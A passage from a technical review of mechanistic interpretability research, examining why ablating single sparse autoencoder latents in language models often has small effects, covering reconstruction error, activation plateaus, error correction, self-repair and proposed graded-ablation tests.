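Hoang and colleagues kept the reconstruction error when they removed groups of latents and measured accuracy, but dropped it from both the baseline and ablated runs when they removed single latents and measured logits. They dropped it because comparing an ablated reconstruction with the original activation would count the reconstruction error as part of the latent's effect. This justifies treating both runs alike, but keeping the error in both would also have worked. Because the edits and measures differ, the two sets of results don't show how much the error matters. Testing the same few hundred latents with and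 without the error would take little compute and would help settle the question.

### A latent that only worked below zero

One unlearning experiment looks at first like strong evidence that the reconstruction error keeps part of what was removed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) studied a latent in gemma-2b-it that responds to text about natural selection and adaptation. They gave the model a multiple-choice biology question and set the latent to various fixed values wherever it was active. At zero, the output did not noticeably change, and the model still gave the correct answer, A, a probability above 0.99. At −5, the output changed very little. The probability of A began to fall between −10 and −15, and at around −18 to −20 the model gave answer C a probability above 0.99.

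Ordinary shrinkage doesn't fit these results. The latent's highest activation on the biology questions was 10.88. If the true strength was 22.5% higher, as in Bal's L1 dictionary, setting the latent to about −2.4 would have removed the concept completely, yet even −5 did almost nothing. If the concept was only fully removed at −18, where the answer flipped, the latent captured at most 38% of it. Removing the evidence for A would also be more likely to spread the model's probability across the answers than to put nearly all of it on C.

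The model's confidence probably hid some of the effect of ablation. Farrell and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options, which favors questions where the right answer has a large lead. If the right answer, A, leads C by 10 logits and an ablation cuts the lead to 7, the probability of A falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

Confidence probably doesn't explain everything, though. As the latent's activation went from about −10 to −19, A's lead over C fell from roughly +4.6 to −4.6 logits, or about one logit per unit of activation. If the response had been equally steep from zero, A would have started with a lead of about 15 logits, and C's probability would have been below one in a million. Farrell and colleagues also report that the logits only began to move between −10 and −15. These results fit better with logits that respond weakly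 to small edits and strongly to large ones.

Other latents may also have carried the relevant information, and the negative values may eventually have outweighed them. Zeroing the related latents together would test this. Farrell and colleagues edited 10 to 50 latents at once in a second model, gemma-2-2b-it, but again used negative values.

The latent's own direction may not matter. To check, Farrell and colleagues still used the encoder to determine where to intervene, but replaced the decoder directions with random ones from the same dictionary. In gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to other text. In gemma-2b-it, the model with the natural-selection latent, the random directions worked about as well as the real ones. The negative values there may have worked largely by adding a large vector wherever the text was about biology. The flipped answer is therefore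 poor evidence that an ordinary ablation had left something behind.

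## Do later layers cancel changes this small?

Farrell and colleagues studied a latent in gemma-2b-it that hardly affected the logits until they pushed it far below zero. This suggests another reason an ablation might have little effect. Even if later layers use the latent's direction and the ablation removes the whole concept, the layers in between may damp such a small change before it reaches the output.

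### Flat regions around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for such damping in GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream vector near the start of the model, at the last token of ten-token texts, and rotated it toward random vectors without changing its length. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, and then it rose. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rose immediately. Researchers use the term "activation plateau" for the region around a real activation where changes have so little effect.

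Rotating a vector by 40 degrees moves its tip by 68% of the vector's length. By the earlier estimate, ablating one of 60 equally strong latents moves the tip by only about 12% of that length, well inside a plateau 40 degrees wide.

Some of the flatness comes from using KL as the measure. KL grows with the square of a small logit shift, so its curve starts flat even if the logits change in proportion to the edit. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, got a step-like KL curve even when they edited the vector after the final layer, where no later layer could cancel anything. They therefore relied on the distance between the edited and unedited vectors at the end of the model. That distance grows slowly and linearly across the plateau, then rises sharply. An ablation that stays inside the plateau should therefore have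 a small but nonzero effect, as Noël found for typical Gemma Scope latents.

The small-edit formula for KL also allows for plateaus, where the sensitivity matrix G is small. The formula should fail only for edits large enough to leave the plateau.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced where plateaus come from in GPT-2 Large. They took two texts that differ only in the last token and gradually moved the residual stream from the first text's vector to the second's. For some pairs, the output stayed near that of the first text (a plateau), then switched quickly to that of the second. For others, it changed steadily. Each additional layer between the edit and the measurement made the switch sharper. Freezing the outputs of the MLP layers eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention had little effect. Plateaus also appeared in a version of the model without LayerNorm,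 the step that rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it.

If plateaus weaken ablations, they should weaken ablations in early layers most. The word latents that Cho and colleagues ablated fit this prediction in the Gemma models but not in Llama-3.1-8B, where early ablations had larger effects than later ones.

Later layers can also shrink a change without any size threshold. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a steering vector to the residual stream and found that the component along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers. If each layer removes the same fraction of any edit, large edits shrink by the same proportion as small ones. The edit's effect may persist despite this decay, because later layers could have read the vector and written its consequences along other directions.

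### Why would a model ignore small changes?

The usual explanation is error correction. Models probably represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Each active feature therefore makes some others appear weakly active, and a model that computes with these features needs a way to ignore such false readings. A random edit mostly adds many weak false readings, so it should have little effect until some become strong enough to be treated as real features.

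Error correction explains tolerance to added noise better than tolerance to ablation. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their account covers inactive features switching on but not active ones weakening. A layer that filters out readings below 1 as noise would remove the effect of a feature rising from 0 to 0.5, but not of one falling from 4 to 0. Tolerating that fall would require a different mechanism, such as a neuron whose output stays constant as long as its total input exceeds some level. Learned robustness of this sort could produce plateaus without error correction.

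### How long is the edit from one latent?

Figures from Giglemiani and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the lengths of single-latent edits and the width of a plateau. At an early layer of GPT-2 small, two real activations were about 40 units apart on average, and their cosine was 0.42 when measured from the dictionary's bias. Two vectors of equal length L at that angle are 40 apart if

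2L²(1 − 0.42) = 40²

so the active latents together write a vector about 37 units long. About 21 latents were active at a time. The strongest supplied 49% of the total activation and the second strongest 10%. Given the average cosines between latents, the strongest contributes a vector of about 28 units, the second about 6 and each of the others a little over 1.

When Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations toward other vectors, the response stopped being linear after 12 to 15 units, on average, and was steepest at 21 to 26. Ablating any latent except the strongest would therefore move the activation too little to leave the linear range. This is only a plausibility check, because these lengths combine averages over many activations and the plateau may be narrower or wider along a latent's own direction. The result does match the general pattern of one strong latent and many weak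 ones.

By the same estimate, joint ablation can have a larger effect than the separate ablations added together. Removing the 20 weaker latents together makes an edit of about 17 units, which is long enough to leave the linear stretch even though none of them does so alone. The edit is this long because their directions overlap; if they were at right angles, it would be only about 8 units.

Ablating enough unrelated latents together can change the output even if ablating each one alone does not. Suppose that later layers cancel any edit up to 10 units long and pass on only the excess. Nine latents, with directions at right angles to each other, each contribute 4 units. Ablating any one has no effect on the output, but ablating all nine makes an edit 12 units long (4 × √9, because of the right angles), and 2 units get through. A joint effect without separate effects is therefore not enough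 to show that latents are duplicates or backups.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) states that the separate effects of latents are guaranteed to add up if the later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the states tested. Its additivity residual is the fraction of variance in the model's behavior that the best sum of single-latent effects doesn't explain. A nonzero residual shows that the later computation isn't affine, but not why, since thresholds and backups can both produce one.

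Ablating a random set of heads of the same size can help distinguish backup heads from a general threshold on edit length. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating eleven attention heads that supply a name in GPT-2 small lowered the correct name's advantage by 1.30, while the effects of ablating them separately summed to 0.67. For a random set of heads, the joint effect was roughly equal to the sum. If the random set's edit was as long, a general threshold should have made its joint effect exceed the sum too, so backup heads are the likelier explanation here.

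### Ablating a latent and doubling it

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jack Lindsey reported an early test of how strongly latents affect the output. Lindsey trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, then multiplied a latent's activation by 0 or 2 on text where the latent was active and measured the average rise in loss. Rescaling latents raised the loss more than random changes did. Lindsey called the results preliminary and noted that random directions are a weak control.

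Ablating a latent also had a much larger effect than doubling its activation. Ablation adds −a·d and doubling adds +a·d, so the two edits have the same length and the small-edit formula gives them the same KL. Loss also has a linear term with opposite signs for the two edits, but it averages out if the model's probabilities are well calibrated. The difference therefore suggests that the response is nonlinear at the size of a single latent's activation. Perhaps later layers saturate, so that removing a latent changes their outputs but doubling its activation hardly does.

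This is some evidence against plateaus as a general explanation of weak ablations, because ablation was the more damaging of the two edits. Giglemiani and colleagues also report that in Lindsey's experiments, dampening a latent affected the output almost as much as ablating it. If the original activation sat in the middle of a wide flat region, dampening should have had much less effect. But only one layer followed the edit, and plateaus sharpen with depth, so a deeper model could behave differently.

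### What a fair random direction looks like

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in earlier comparisons with random directions. They edited the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small at every position in about 2 million tokens of web text and recorded the average KL divergence. The edits ranged from 0 to 101 units, while two real activations were about 82 units apart on average.

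Earlier experiments moved the activation x toward a target t, along the direction t − x. Because this direction includes −x, an edit that goes a quarter of the way to t removes a quarter of every feature in x while adding a quarter of t. Adding a latent's direction d doesn't scale down the existing features in this way, so comparing the two kinds of edit isn't fair.

Lee and Heimersheim replaced t − x with t₁ − t₂, the difference between two other vectors drawn either from real activations or from a normal distribution with the same covariance. Both versions changed the output less than the corresponding t − x directions, and their effects were nearly the same. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that the output was especially sensitive to changes toward real activations, but Heimersheim later added a note that subtracting x may largely explain that result.

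All the sparse autoencoder latents tested changed the output more than isotropic random directions, which spread evenly over all dimensions. Whether they changed it more than the covariance-matched directions depended on the type of dictionary and its L0. The covariance-matched directions also changed the output more than isotropic ones. This strengthens the earlier doubt about Noël's comparison with untrained latents, because that comparison didn't match covariance.

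Edits along latent directions had stronger effects when the latents came from dictionaries with a lower L0. The model was more sensitive to these directions. The edits had fixed lengths, so the difference didn't arise because each latent had to supply more of the vector. This sensitivity may also contribute to the larger ablation effects in sparser dictionaries.

At similar L0 values of about 30, latents from dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output had the weakest effects. Latents trained to match later activations as well had weaker effects than standard latents for short edits, but the gap narrowed as the edits got longer. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite, and suggest that output-trained latents are more evenly spread over all dimensions. They also caution that comparing dictionaries at the same L0 may be unfair, because output-trained ones preserve more of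 the model's performance at that L0. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that standard latents have weak effects because their directions matter less to the model.

None of this measures ablation directly. Lee and Heimersheim added the directions of latents that were alive but inactive in the text. Their curves show how the model responds to an unexpected latent, which may differ from how it responds when an active one is removed. Lindsey's comparison between ablation and doubling suggests that adding a latent's direction can have a smaller effect than removing it, and an inactive latent may also be irrelevant to the text.

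### Do latents leave the plateau sooner than mixtures?

If error correction protects real features and suppresses everything else, an edit along one feature should leave the plateau sooner than an equally long edit spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, using six types of direction. They rotated the vector at layer 2 toward each of two directions and toward mixtures of them, then measured the change at the second-to-last layer. They recorded the angle at which this change crossed a threshold. The threshold for each pair was half the weaker direction's maximum response.

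Let x and y be the components of an edit along the two directions, each divided by the amount needed to cross the threshold alone. They fitted the boundary of the plateau with

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, an equal mixture reaches the boundary at the same rescaled length as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The last column of the table gives this extra distance.

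| Direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Extra distance for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between texts that differ in one concept | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4.3% |
| Optimized to change later activations (MELBO) | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 3.3% |
| Difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 0.8% |
| Greatest variation in activations (PCA) | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 0.5% |
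| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 0.5% |

The values of p for latents are clearly above 2, but the practical difference is small. They come from only the 33 most active latents of one Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, whereas the result for single-concept differences held in six models. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true features and fell toward 2 as the directions rotated away from them. Latents that only roughly match the model's features could therefore give a lower p than the features themselves would.

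Because p is 2.28, close to 2, the effects of ablating several latents together mostly combine. If each latent had a fully independent threshold, p would be very large, and several edits below their own thresholds would do little together. If the two-direction pattern extends to ten directions and removal works like addition, ablating ten latents together would be enough to leave the plateau, even if each contributed only 37% of the change it would need by itself.

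The method rescales each direction by its own threshold, so the exponent doesn't show how sensitive the model is to latents overall. An earlier research update, *Finding features in transformers*, compared the thresholds themselves in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Edits along directions between languages, programming languages or genders left the plateau early. In most cases, edits along latents left it about as late as edits along random directions, even when the latents were among the most active on the input. The two results are compatible, because latents can be slightly more effective than mixtures of latents and still need a long edit to leave the plateau.

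Plateaus also appear to depend on how latents combine. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations by replacing each active latent with another that activates about as often, and in one version they also matched the cosines to the strongest latent. Moving real activations toward the matched version changed the output almost as early as moving them toward other real activations. But the artificial activations had weaker plateaus than real ones. Reconstructions of real activations did have plateaus, so reconstruction error wasn't the main cause of the weakening. An ablated activation keeps all but one of its original latents, so it may keep most of its plateau too, but Giglemiani and colleagues left thresholds for individual latents to future work.

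### Self-repair and a test for thresholds

Self-repair can also hide the effect of an ablation. Unlike a plateau, where small edits have disproportionately little effect, self-repair can offset the same fraction of a small edit as of a large one. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), ablating one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Part of the repair came from LayerNorm, which scales up what remains when the vector gets shorter. This offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Neurons that normally oppose the head's output also contributed, by opposing it less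 once the head was gone. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. To reduce KL to 1% of its full value, self-repair would have to cancel about 90% of the logit shift. These studies ablated heads and layers, so they don't show that single latents get this much repair.

To look for a threshold, researchers can remove a latent by degrees:

h → h − t·a·d

Here t = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, t = 1 is the usual ablation, and larger values continue in the same direction. If the response is proportional, doubling t doubles the logit shift and roughly quadruples KL. Proportional self-repair makes the logit shift smaller, but it still grows linearly with t. If there is a plateau, the shift stays small up to some value of t and then grows much faster.

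Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a similar test on neurons in four models that judge statements true or false. They varied the true-or-false signal in one or two important neurons from its normal value through zero to its opposite, and measured how much later components contributed to the answer. Straight lines fitted at three values predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a typical error of 9% of the range. Later components responded in proportion to the signal removed, with no sign of a threshold. But the edited neurons accounted for more than half of the models' preference for the correct answer, so the edits may have been too large to stay inside a plateau, and the same test on weak latents could give a different result.

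*SALVE* (2025) gradually suppressed the main latent for a class in an image classifier and plotted accuracy against the amount of suppression. The curves were nearly identical across ten autoencoders trained from different seeds. As with joint ablations, however, accuracy can stay flat while the logits change steadily, so a sudden drop in accuracy isn't evidence of a plateau. Researchers should also plot each token separately, because averaging over tokens with thresholds at different lengths can produce a smooth rise.

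A threshold at t = 3 would not by itself show that the model uses the latent, because a long enough edit in almost any direction changes the output. Covariance-matched random edits of the same length are the necessary control. If they cross the threshold at the same point, small changes in general have little effect on the output. That may be what happened in gemma-2b-it, where random decoder directions removed about as much knowledge as the real ones.

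Researchers can also run the test without pushing a latent far below zero. They first make an unrelated edit that moves the vector close to the edge of its plateau, then ablate the latent at its normal activation. If the plateau was masking the latent's effect, the ablation should now shift the logits much more than it did from the original vector, and more than a random edit of the same length would.
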